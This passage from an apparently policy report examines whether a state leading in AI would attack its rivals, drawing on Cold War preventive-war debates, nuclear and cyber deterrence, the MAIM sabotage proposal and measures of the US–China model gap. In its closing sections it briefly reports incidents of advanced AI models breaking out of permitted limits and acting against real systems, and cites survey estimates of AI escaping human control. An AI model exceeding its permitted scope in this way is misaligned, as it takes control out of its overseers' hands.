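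The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the bomb, favoured attacking at once. In his best-known remark, he asks why anyone who would bomb the Soviets tomorrow would not do it today. *Life* magazine published the remark in an article after his death in 1957, so its wording is uncertain.

*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces similar ideas among American officers. They believed no defence could stop most of a bomber fleet once it was airborne, so the safest course was to destroy it on the ground. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini urged the government to revise its idea of aggression and prepare to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the board's report to the White House with these recommendations in brackets, because they thought the decision belonged to the president.

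Some of this is closer to pre-emption, though Gentile calls all of it preventive war. The Bikini board worried mainly about a surprise attack, and Defense Secretary James Forrestal wrote of an "incipient attack" in his covering letter. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, went further. He had largely written a wartime bombing survey that defined an act of war to include simply building a force intended for America's eventual destruction, and by that standard the Soviet Union was already an aggressor.

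Officials could write such things in classified memoranda, but saying them in public was riskier. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test and two months into the Korean War, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech, but Matthews kept his job until the next year, when Truman made him ambassador to Ireland. Anderson recommended preventive war in an interview soon after the Boston speech, and the Air Force chief of staff relieved him of his command. On 1 September Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries.

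Historians disagree about how much support the idea had. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Gentile quotes, remembered it as a live issue among "a very small but earnest minority". Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), found such thinking surprisingly widespread, including near the top of the government. Russell Buhite and Christopher Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990) follows the discussion to 1955 and also treats it as more serious than earlier accounts did. Anderson's dismissal fits either view, because a government has reason to silence a general who talks publicly about an attack, and even more reason if it is privately considering one.

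### NSC-68 and the Eisenhower government

In April 1950 a group of officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department completed NSC-68, a review of American strategy prompted by the Soviet bomb. They expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by mid-1954, which left the United States limited time to use its advantage. War was one of four courses they considered.

NSC-68 began by calling preventive war "generally unacceptable to Americans", but the first argument it developed was military. It argued that an atomic attack alone would not force the Kremlin to surrender, and that Soviet forces could still take most or all of Eurasia. Western Europe would suffer crippling damage in the long struggle that followed. NSC-68 also argued that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", and that many people would doubt the war was just, which would make it hard to build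 a satisfactory international order afterwards. It recommended a rapid military build-up instead. It did support pre-emption, in which the United States would strike first, if possible, when a Soviet attack was on its way.

When Dwight Eisenhower took office in January 1953, the United States no longer had a shortage of bombs, and by the end of the year it had about ten for every Soviet one. But the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August. In September Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of an indefinite arms race might drive the country to war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". This is the second route to war in Powell's model, in which a state fights because permanent deterrence would cost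 more than war.

In the spring of 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat. General Matthew Ridgway, the Army chief of staff, objected that this violated every principle on which the nation was founded. In August Eisenhower told reporters that he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed a preventive war. NSC 5501, his government's policy paper of January 1955, stated that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war".

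Eisenhower also had practical objections. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok. In terms of the payoff condition, he doubted that *G*, the gain from a successful attack, was worth much.

### What the monopoly yielded

A country can also press a lead by making threats, and the United States made few. At a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket if the stalling continued. Avey explains that Molotov deliberately took a hard line at the conference to show that the bomb did not intimidate the Soviet Union.

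In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its monopoly under certain conditions. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to the task, proposed at the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. No country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would dispose of its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet government wanted a ban on the weapons, and the destruction of existing ones, to come first. That December ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement it failed. The plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while American scientists still knew how to build a bomb, so the Soviets had grounds to see it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. But Truman did not back the plan with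 a threat of war, as Russell would have done.

The Berlin blockade gives the best evidence on whether the bomb affected Soviet behaviour. In June 1948 the Soviet Union defied the only nuclear power by cutting the land routes to the western half of the city. But it left the air corridors open, did not jam the radars on which the airlift relied, and let food and coal keep entering from its own zone. It lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having stopped the creation of a West German state. Avey attributes some of this caution to fear of atomic attack. He has good evidence that Stalin took the weapon seriously, including a remark in 1950 that a few bombs could destroy Moscow, but little direct evidence that it shaped his decisions on Berlin. The one American attempt at a nuclear signal was weak, because none of the B-29 bombers that Washington sent to Britain could carry an atomic bomb.

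Avey agrees with the historian David Holloway that the monopoly probably made the Soviet Union more careful about using force and less willing to compromise. Stalin kept control of Eastern Europe, and Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

### China in 1963 and 1964

The United States had more than 22,000 nuclear weapons by 1961 and China had none, so a shortage of bombs cannot explain why the Americans left China's nuclear programme alone. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson's *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000) reconstructs the American debate from declassified documents.

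President Kennedy took the Chinese programme very seriously. He made his unsuccessful approach to Moscow in July 1963 through Averell Harriman, who was there to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. The Joint Chiefs studied a conventional air attack, and other officials considered covert sabotage.

Robert Johnson of the State Department argued in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of attacking China's nuclear facilities. American intelligence might not know of every site, and China could rebuild. On 15 September, seven weeks before the presidential election, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike. They kept open the options of hitting the facilities if fighting with China broke out for some other reason and of acting jointly with Moscow.

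These officials expected a strike to succeed only in part, and they thought they could live with a Chinese bomb. The episode therefore suggests that a leader may hold back when *G* is small, even against an opponent with no nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone expects a government to see the stakes as small when its rival is about to build superintelligence.

### Restraint, or a lead that was not decisive

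The practical obstacles alone would probably have prevented a war before 1950. The United States had too few bombs, and even a successful attack would have left the Soviet army free to occupy Western Europe. In the payoff condition, losing Western Europe is part of *C*, the losses that come even with success.

But the shortage was partly the government's own choice. For fiscal 1950 the armed services asked for $29 billion, but Truman sent Congress a defence budget of $14.24 billion. Battle notes that Truman feared provoking the Soviets by appearing to rearm. Truman also kept the bombs out of military custody. A government that meant to exploit its monopoly would have built bombs and bombers faster, so the arsenal was small because the government lacked aggressive intent as well as means.

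Moral objections clearly influenced Truman, though he did not rule out using the bomb. In July 1948 he told officials that it killed women and children and was not a military weapon. Two months later he approved NSC 30, which required the armed forces to be ready to use atomic weapons, and he told Forrestal that he would order their use if necessary. But he refused to start a war. Gentile gives great weight to the American ideal of never throwing the first punch, which made even advocates of preventive war speak cryptically. The taboo on any use of nuclear weapons mostly developed later.

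War-weariness helps explain American restraint in the early years, when the armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to 1.5 million. It explains less in 1950, when the country was fighting in Korea and rearming. Overconfidence about how long the monopoly would last may also have made war seem less urgent. In July 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet test in August 1949 showed that this was wrong, but the United States still did not attack, even though it had far more atomic bombs.

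Preventive war always faced at least one practical objection. While the United States was safe from atomic attack, it had too few bombs to win, and by the time it had enough, the Soviet Union could retaliate against Europe and perhaps against American cities. American leaders did reject preventive war on principle, and some of them said so in secret as well as in public. But the American lead was not decisive, so they never had to apply the principle to a war they expected to win with few losses.

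An AI leader might face some of the same difficulties. Like the bomb in 1945, a laboratory breakthrough would have to be turned into a force that can disarm a rival, and a few trained models would not replace missing sensors, missiles or drones. That delay could be shorter with AI, because copying a model takes computing power rather than plutonium and assembly crews, and the model could help design the missing equipment. China and Russia also have nuclear arsenals that directly threaten the American homeland, whereas the Soviet army of 1949 posed no such threat. If AI removed that threat, the leader's advisers could promise what Harmon's committee could not, a quick surrender with the leader's allies unharmed. And if the attack disabled weapons and computers and killed few people, Eisenhower's question about what to do with the ruins would not arise.

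## Fear of nuclear and cyber retaliation

A leader that tried to disarm China, Russia or the United States and failed could expect nuclear retaliation, which makes *L* in the payoff condition enormous. As this report uses the terms, a leader that holds back for this reason is deterred rather than restrained, but its rivals are just as safe as long as they can retaliate. Experts disagree about whether AI could take that ability away.

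### How a weak state deters a strong one

Governments secure a second-strike capability by hiding weapons on submarines, moving them on trucks, burying them in hardened silos and protecting the communications that carry the order to fire.

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that nuclear weapons let a state devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. James Fearon builds on this point in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, using North Korea as an example of a weak state that nuclear weapons make safe. North Korea does not need to win a battle to survive, so the American advantage of thousands of warheads does not make an invasion any safer. That advantage has not noticeably helped Washington make North Korea stop building nuclear weapons either.

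Fearon compares great-power wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and nuclear confrontations to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him, so he would accept more risk.

The auction also shows that fear of nuclear retaliation deters conquest far more reliably than it deters coercion over lesser matters. A government will risk its cities to avoid being conquered, but probably not to keep an uninhabited island or a favourable trade deal. Fearon accepts that a state with AI-enhanced forces might sometimes seize marginal territory from a nuclear power.

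### Fearon's argument that AI will not change this

A leading state could escape retaliation only by destroying a rival's whole arsenal in one blow, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", or by stopping nearly every weapon the rival launched. Fearon thinks both are unlikely, even for a state with superintelligence.

His main reason is the complexity of the attack, in which thousands of steps have to go right. The attacker must simultaneously find and destroy several submarines, mobile launchers, bombers that may be in the air, and weapons in hidden or deeply buried stores. Replacing people with machines removes some human error but adds hardware and software that can also fail.

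The attacker would also lack information that no AI system could work out, however intelligent. If a general picks a plan by tossing a coin in private, an AI system cannot know the result before the order goes out. Nobody can rehearse the real attack either, because a disarming strike happens once, against an opponent who is trying to spoil it. Engineers, by contrast, can improve an air traffic system by watching it run every day. An AI system might produce a better simulation of the strike, but its owners would struggle to tell whether the forecast was more accurate or more misleading.

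The rival can respond, often cheaply, by building decoys, disconnecting its command systems from outside networks and using printed code tables. Fearon relays a suggestion that if sensors made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put them in Lake Superior, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. Worry about American missile defence seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Hacking is not an obvious way around these measures, because much of the technology is simple. LawAI, a research institute, notes in a commentary that the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment.

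Some countermeasures would make the world more dangerous. For example, a state that feared interference with its missiles in flight could program them before launch to need no further contact, but then nobody could call them back.

Fearon concedes that he has no counter-measure to offer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who command nuclear weapons. He considers near-universal mind control fanciful, and adds that nuclear deterrence might not be among the five worst problems in such a world.

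### Could AI find the submarines?

Several specialists are less confident than Fearon. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms control negotiator, has warned that ubiquitous sensors and big data analysis could together let states reliably detect submarines and mobile missiles. James Johnson expects AI to make hunting for mobile arsenals faster, cheaper and more effective, possibly without attackers needing to use nuclear weapons. Lin (2025) quotes both in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, a review of Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). Fearon relies on Geist's book for much of his technical argument.

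Geist's reply concerns sensor fusion, which combines data from many sensors into one picture. Some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false signals. To decide which data to ignore, the analyst needs a theory of what the enemy is doing, but that theory cannot come entirely from the data in doubt. Geist also argues from theoretical computer science that any set of readings is compatible with many possible situations on the battlefield. More readings rule some of these out, but the computing needed to combine them can grow faster than anyone can add computers. The answer may then arrive after the submarines have moved, too late to be useful.

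Lin admires the book but notes two limits to the second argument. The proof covers the worst case, and real battlefields may be easier. An approximate answer may also be good enough and take far less computing than an exact one. These limits matter less if the attacker must find everything. The defender can also bring the problem closer to the worst case by choosing where to hide and how to deceive.

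 The defender also chooses where to hide and how to deceive, and so can push the problem towards the hard cases.

Geist's last argument, which resembles Fearon's, is that a rival will develop counter-measures while the leader builds sensors. The rival knows its own forces better than the leader does, can test counter-measures on them, and can use AI to design those counter-measures.

Pimpale (2026) makes the newest case on the other side in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. The longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, considers an attack "out of the blue" in peacetime. Most of a country's weapons are then in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose locations the attacker already knows, and only a handful of submarines are hidden at sea, so the attacker has far less to search for. But if five submarines are at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance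 of sinking each, at least one escapes in about 41% of cases, and a single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Pimpale also notes that alliances may force an attacker to disarm several countries at once.

The dispute is partly about how quickly each side can build what it needs. A rival that recognises the danger late may not finish its counter-measures in time. The leader also has to build systems such as sensors and interceptors, and Fearon stresses that turning a brilliant design into a working military force takes many small decisions.

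### The survival sum

Suppose a rival has 100 weapons, and a first strike destroys each with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all 100 is *q*¹⁰⁰, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − *q*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 10% |
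| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% |

In the earlier example with *L* = 500, the leader needed a chance of success above about 0.92. If one surviving weapon counts as failure, even the strike in the second row has a 0.905 chance of success, just below that threshold.

Missile defence improves the attacker's odds because it only has to stop the weapons that survive the first strike. If the strike destroys 99% of weapons and interceptors stop 90% of the rest, each weapon has a 0.1% chance of getting through, which moves the leader from the first row to the second. Fearon thinks near-perfect defence is even harder to achieve than a perfect first strike, because a rival can use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. The rival could also smuggle bombs in, as traffickers do with drugs.

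The calculation changes if failures are correlated. The whole attack might depend on one piece of intelligence that has a 99% chance of being right, so that the attack destroys all 100 weapons if the intelligence is right and none if it is wrong. Each weapon still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and an average of one still survives. But the chance that any survive drops from 63% to 1%, and in that 1% of cases the rival has all 100. With the earlier figures for *G*, *C* and *V*, the leader would attack unless it estimated the loss from facing the full arsenal at 4,900 or more, 49 times the gain from success.

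A strike can also fail because of a shared flaw, in addition to the independent failures. If there is a 5% chance that the rival has an undetected deception that would save at least one weapon, the chance of destroying every weapon in the second row falls from 0.905 to about 0.86. Better missiles and sensors cannot raise that chance above 0.95 unless they also expose the deception.

Even extensive testing would leave doubt about whether an attack would succeed. To be 95% confident that a weapon fails less than once in a thousand attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Those trials would not reveal a flaw that appears only when the whole attack runs against a real enemy. A sensible leader would therefore allow for the possibility that the model behind a forecast of 99% success is wrong. If the leader thinks there is a one-in-five chance of that, and that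 the attack would then have a 50% chance of success, the overall probability of success drops to about 89%, below the threshold.

That reasoning discourages attacks on rivals in calm times. Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. In the sketch, this fear makes *V*, the value of not attacking, negative. At *V* = −300, the threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.35, so even a strike with only a 37% chance of destroying everything (the first row of the table) becomes better than not attacking.

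### Cyber retaliation

A rival could also threaten to retaliate with cyberattacks on power, banking or military networks. This threat is a weaker deterrent than a nuclear one, partly because much of the damage can be repaired. Engineers can restore a network in days or months, unlike a destroyed city. Fearon similarly argues that an attacker who disabled nuclear command systems would gain only a temporary advantage, and would have to follow up with physical force or overthrow the government. A leader that feared only cyber retaliation would have an *L* closer to 50 than to 500 in the earlier example, and would need a chance of success of 0.67 instead of 0.92.

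Retaliation also depends on the victim identifying the attacker. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, observes that a large physical attack would be obvious, whereas sabotage and cyberattacks might stay covert. A leader that expects its victim to blame an accident, a criminal gang or another country has little reason to fear retaliation.

A leading country that has handed much of its economy and army to AI systems has more to lose from a network outage than a rival that has not. This favours the rival, but the leader may also have the best tools for preventing outages. Fearon reasons that if AI greatly improves cyber offence, it should also greatly improve defence, for example by helping defenders find and remove intruders quickly, so the net effect is unclear when both sides have similar systems. A government therefore cannot use a test of how well a model breaks into computers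 to predict who would win, because the test does not measure whether a defender with the same model would have fixed the vulnerability first.

Fearon says that a state able to clear its own networks of intruders while disabling its enemy's command systems could gain a great deal in a conventional war, at least for a while. Cyber deterrence would therefore weaken as an AI lead grew, probably well before nuclear deterrence did. Until then, having intruders in each other's networks might make both sides somewhat more cautious, because a commander who suspects that an enemy is inside the network will trust complicated plans less.

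Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) offer a more hopeful example in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which may be why nobody has taken down the American power grid.

### Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their second campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. Amazon said that drones directly struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region went offline, and cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first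 confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of AWS's size.

*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the outages disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site for its possible role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Several news organisations had reported that American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on AWS, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the war. Amazon declined to comment on the claim, and no outsider has established whether the strikes affected any military work.

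Data centres are hard to defend against air attack. They are large and conspicuous, and their owners have mostly guarded against intruders on the ground, with fences and cameras. Sam Winter-Levy, whom Kahn quotes, pointed out that an attacker can take a site offline by hitting its cooling equipment, without damaging the computers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that data centres in the region might need missile defence.

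These strikes are good evidence that a much weaker country can damage infrastructure that AI depends on, but not that the prospect of such damage deters anyone, since the United States and Israel had already attacked. The sites were also close to Iran. Data centres in Virginia or inland China would be much harder to reach, and striking them would be far more likely to start a nuclear war.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

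Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack, but this sabotage would come while the bid was still under way. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers deter each other because each could destroy the other in reply. The sabotage could range from covert interference with training to physical damage. They argue that if every great power expected it, none would try to seize a monopoly on superintelligence.

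Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the analogy is loose. MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since the saboteur acts before the leader has attacked anyone. It does not depend on attribution either, because a project that expects disruption has a reason to slow down regardless of who would cause it. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They want governments to agree on steps of escalation, discuss their red lines and eventually verify each other's conduct, and they see the arrangement as a way to gain some years until states can build something more stable.

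RAND's researchers doubt both the means and the intelligence, as the discussion of preventive war above described. They have other objections. One, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, is that a state gives up its project if it halts and loses its project if a rival sabotages it, so it might as well continue. The objection is easy to put in symbols. Let *s* be the chance of sabotage, *W* the value of finishing the project, and *K* any harm from sabotage beyond the loss of the project. Compared with halting, racing is worth

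$$(1-s)W - sK$$

If *K* is zero, a state benefits from racing whenever it has any chance of not being stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja argue, in effect, that *K* is not zero, because a state that raced on would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and its rivals would take its defiance as proof of hostile intent and consider stronger measures. But as *K* grows, MAIM becomes more like an ordinary threat of war.

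Another RAND objection comes from Michael Mazarr, who argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that MAIM reverses what kept the Cold War peaceful. Each superpower knew that it could not get away with striking first, whereas under MAIM both would have to stand ready to strike first on ambiguous evidence. He and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates this danger even without MAIM, and that agreed steps and red lines would reduce it.

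They favour drawing the red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. David Abecassis, a critic of the proposal, thinks such research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. In either case, rivals would have to detect the research, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing another country's progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence, including a clear red line and a credible threat, and finds that it falls short in its current form.

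The two camps also disagree about how far data centres should be protected. Mazarr would harden, hide and disperse AI infrastructure so that nobody could hope to disable it. Hendrycks and Khoja would discourage hardening that a rival might see as a drastic escalation, because MAIM works only while projects remain vulnerable. The Gulf strikes suggest that many sites are vulnerable now, but an attack by one great power on another's territory would carry nuclear risk.

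MAIM also works only for a limited time. Mazarr and his colleagues point out that a state could prevent an attack altogether if it reached superintelligence before its rivals acted. The threat is therefore most useful before a lead becomes decisive, but that is also when rivals have the least evidence that it will. If they wait for better evidence, nuclear weapons may be the only threat they have left.

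## Uncertainty about the size and duration of the lead

In practice, the leader has to guess *p*, the chance that an attack succeeds, which the calculations above treat as known. The guess depends on how far ahead the leader is, how long its lead will last, whether it can turn better AI models into power, and whether its own systems will follow orders.

If a leader is 90% sure of each of these and the doubts are independent, it is only about 66% sure of all four. That is just below the 67% it needed in the earlier example, where failure was a tolerable setback. If failure meant nuclear retaliation, it would have to be about 98% sure of each.

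A leader that doubts its lead will last also expects less from waiting, so doubt is a weaker reason to hold back than it seems. In the example, with *L* = 50 and a 66% chance of success, attacking is worth about 38 and peace is worth 40, so slight pessimism about the future would reverse the decision.

### Measuring the gap between models

The research organisation Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). It uses the index to compare the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. Since January 2026 the open models have lagged by an average of four months. An earlier estimate was three months. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese and most of the strongest closed ones are American, so people often read the figure as a rough measure of the American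 lead.

In April 2026 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of about two months.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference, as some of CAISI's scores show.

| Test | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
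|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

CAISI estimated DeepSeek's cybersecurity score from a sample of the problems. CAISI's overall figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's own because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public, though it is part of one of the competing governments. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page similarly gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, longer than the general figure. The cyber gap matters more than the average to a government considering sabotage.

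These comparisons can miss unreleased models. CAISI compared only models that companies had released, and Epoch's list includes an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without a score. A firm that uses its best model privately for months is therefore further ahead than the figures indicate, and a Chinese laboratory could be doing the same. The gap between open and closed models also differs from the gap between China and the United States, because Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3.6 Plus without releasing it for download and Google gives Gemma 4 away. The scores are also imprecise. Epoch gives Kimi K2.6, a leading Chinese open model, a range of about 148 to 159 on its index, which overlaps with GPT-5.5's range of 155 to 166.

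The most capable models are also becoming harder to measure. METR, another research organisation, estimates the length of task that a model can complete on half its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a human. In May 2026 it warned that its current tasks could not give reliable estimates above 16 hours, a level that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached. The tasks could not reliably distinguish a model that manages 20-hour tasks from one that manages 200-hour tasks.

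A rival that is eight months behind today may not take eight months to catch up, because it could steal a model. Miles Brundage argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the rival would then be limited mainly by the computing power it has for adapting and running the stolen model.

### From better models to more power

A better AI model does not immediately give a state a stronger military. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a discussion whose participants thought benchmarks were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system can automate much of research and development, work on its own for long periods, or affect military outcomes.

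*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 national security practitioners and experts, held between April and July 2026. Most had worked for the American government. Several complained that military data sits in separate systems that cannot exchange it. One thought that officials overestimate what AI can do now and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. Another expected the military that learns fastest to do best even if its AI is slightly worse.

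The United States could be eight months ahead in AI models and still have no usable military lead. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks AGI's most important military effects may depend on who uses it to make weapons production radically more efficient. Success at that depends largely on a country's government and society. In the same volume, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the United States reach AGI first if China expects to make better use of the technology.

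The leader also has to trust its own systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. None of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity questions was highly confident that operators could regain control of a system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. In July and August 2026, AI companies and testers disclosed several incidents in which advanced models had broken out of their permitted limits and acted against real systems.

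Measuring rivals better would not remove this doubt, and a larger lead could increase it if the lead depended on a system that nobody had used in war. A leader could reduce the danger by using AI only to design weapons and having people operate them, but it would lose some of the speed that made its lead valuable.

### How governments acted on mistaken estimates

In the mid-1950s American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have several hundred long-range bombers by the end of the decade, but it had fewer than 200. Fear of this "bomber gap" led Congress to add about $900 million for bombers in 1956. Fear of a "missile gap" followed. In the late 1950s American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles in the early 1960s, but in September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current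 Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers.

The United States was ahead in deliverable nuclear weapons throughout these years, but poor information kept it from recognising how far ahead it was. This may have discouraged it from exploiting the lead, but it also made the country build bombers and missiles faster.

Better information made a surprise attack look more practical, because the government now knew how few Soviet missiles it would have to destroy. In the same month, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen wrote a study of such an attack. He thought it had a fair chance of success, though surviving weapons might have killed millions of Americans. Kennedy did not order the attack, and some of his staff were appalled that anyone had studied it.

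The CIA overestimated the American lead in nuclear weapons. It forecast a Soviet bomb for mid-1953, and a CIA report still gave that date three weeks after the Soviet test of August 1949. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples from the explosion, but some senior officials needed further evidence before they accepted that the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. If the forecast encouraged patience, it did so by making officials confident in the lead rather than uncertain about it.

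American intelligence both underestimated and overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a nuclear weapons programme much more advanced than the intelligence agencies had believed. In October 2002 the agencies erred the other way, expressing high confidence that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes, although the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear question. President Bush treated the remaining doubt as a reason to act, arguing that the United States could not wait for final proof, which might come in the form of a mushroom cloud.

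Doubt alone therefore predicts little about how a state will act. American leaders built more weapons when they were unsure of the strength of a nuclear-armed Soviet Union, but invaded a much weaker Iraq when they were unsure what weapons it had.

### Fear of a rival's hidden lead

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps begins her warning about the ambiguous period before AGI with the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive assumes the worst and builds up its own forces, and it may come to see striking early as safer than falling behind. AI makes this worse because outsiders cannot easily see progress in private code, data and computing clusters, whereas they can count missiles.

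For that reason Kreps would rather see fast progress towards AGI that rivals can observe than a long period of secrecy. Governments and firms could publish test results, disclose how much computing power they use, and let others check their energy use. She admits that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that does not. Her optimism also depends on rivals staying fairly close, because seeing a huge American lead clearly might frighten China more than seeing it vaguely.

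The end of the missile gap illustrates the danger. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, publicly described how far ahead the United States was. Historians often cite Nikita Khrushchev's wish to correct that imbalance as one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year.

Mueller thinks leaders' beliefs about AI matter more than what it can do. He advises a government that leads in AI not to exaggerate the technology's military potential while its rival feels insecure. The US government would find this difficult because AI companies and their supporters influence public expectations more than it does, and big claims help them attract investment.

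Neither Kreps nor Mueller has data on how often such fears would lead to war. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, 54% of respondents expected AI to increase the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7% expected it to reduce the risk. Respondents were also divided over whether there would be reliable warning signs before AGI arrived, with 39% confident and 39% sceptical. Officials might therefore make decisions with little agreed evidence, but the survey does not show what they would decide.

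The Modern War Institute suggests that chronic uncertainty in the nuclear balance could drive states to build more weapons and spy more aggressively, but could also make a first strike less tempting. In the payoff condition, doubt about whether the leader can find every missile lowers *p*, while fear that the rival is secretly catching up lowers *V*. A secretly strong rival would also be harder to defeat, so a careful leader would lower both numbers, while a frightened one might consider only what happens if it waits.

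### Could a leader know that its lead was decisive?

A leader can test parts of an attack, for example by hunting its own submarines or practising breaking into copies of its rival's software. But it cannot rehearse the whole attack, as Fearon noted, and probing the rival's actual defences might prompt the rival to change them. The Modern War Institute expects large advantages in finding hidden nuclear forces to be short-lived and hard to assess at the time. A leader might therefore not learn that its lead was decisive until it had used or lost it.

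In the meantime, the leading state would have to rely on advice, some of it from AI. Suppose an AI system puts the chance of successfully disarming a nuclear power at 97%. Thousands of accurate forecasts would be good reason to trust a system on weather or sales, but no comparable record exists for disarming a nuclear power. Mueller thinks decisions about war will be among the hardest things for AGI to predict, because they involve many factors and there are few historical cases. Asking a second model would add little if both had learned from the same intelligence reports.

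Small errors also accumulate. If each inference in a chain of ten has an independent 99% chance of being right, the whole chain is right only about 90% of the time, below the 92% needed when failure brings nuclear retaliation. Kreps acknowledges that AI could compound mistaken assumptions if governments treat its output as neutral truth.

Officials may struggle to notice any of this. Some respondents told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that the American government cannot test advanced systems itself and relies on the companies that sell them. A president given a confident forecast by such a system might feel much less doubt than one who hears generals disagree, even though the chance of failure is the same.

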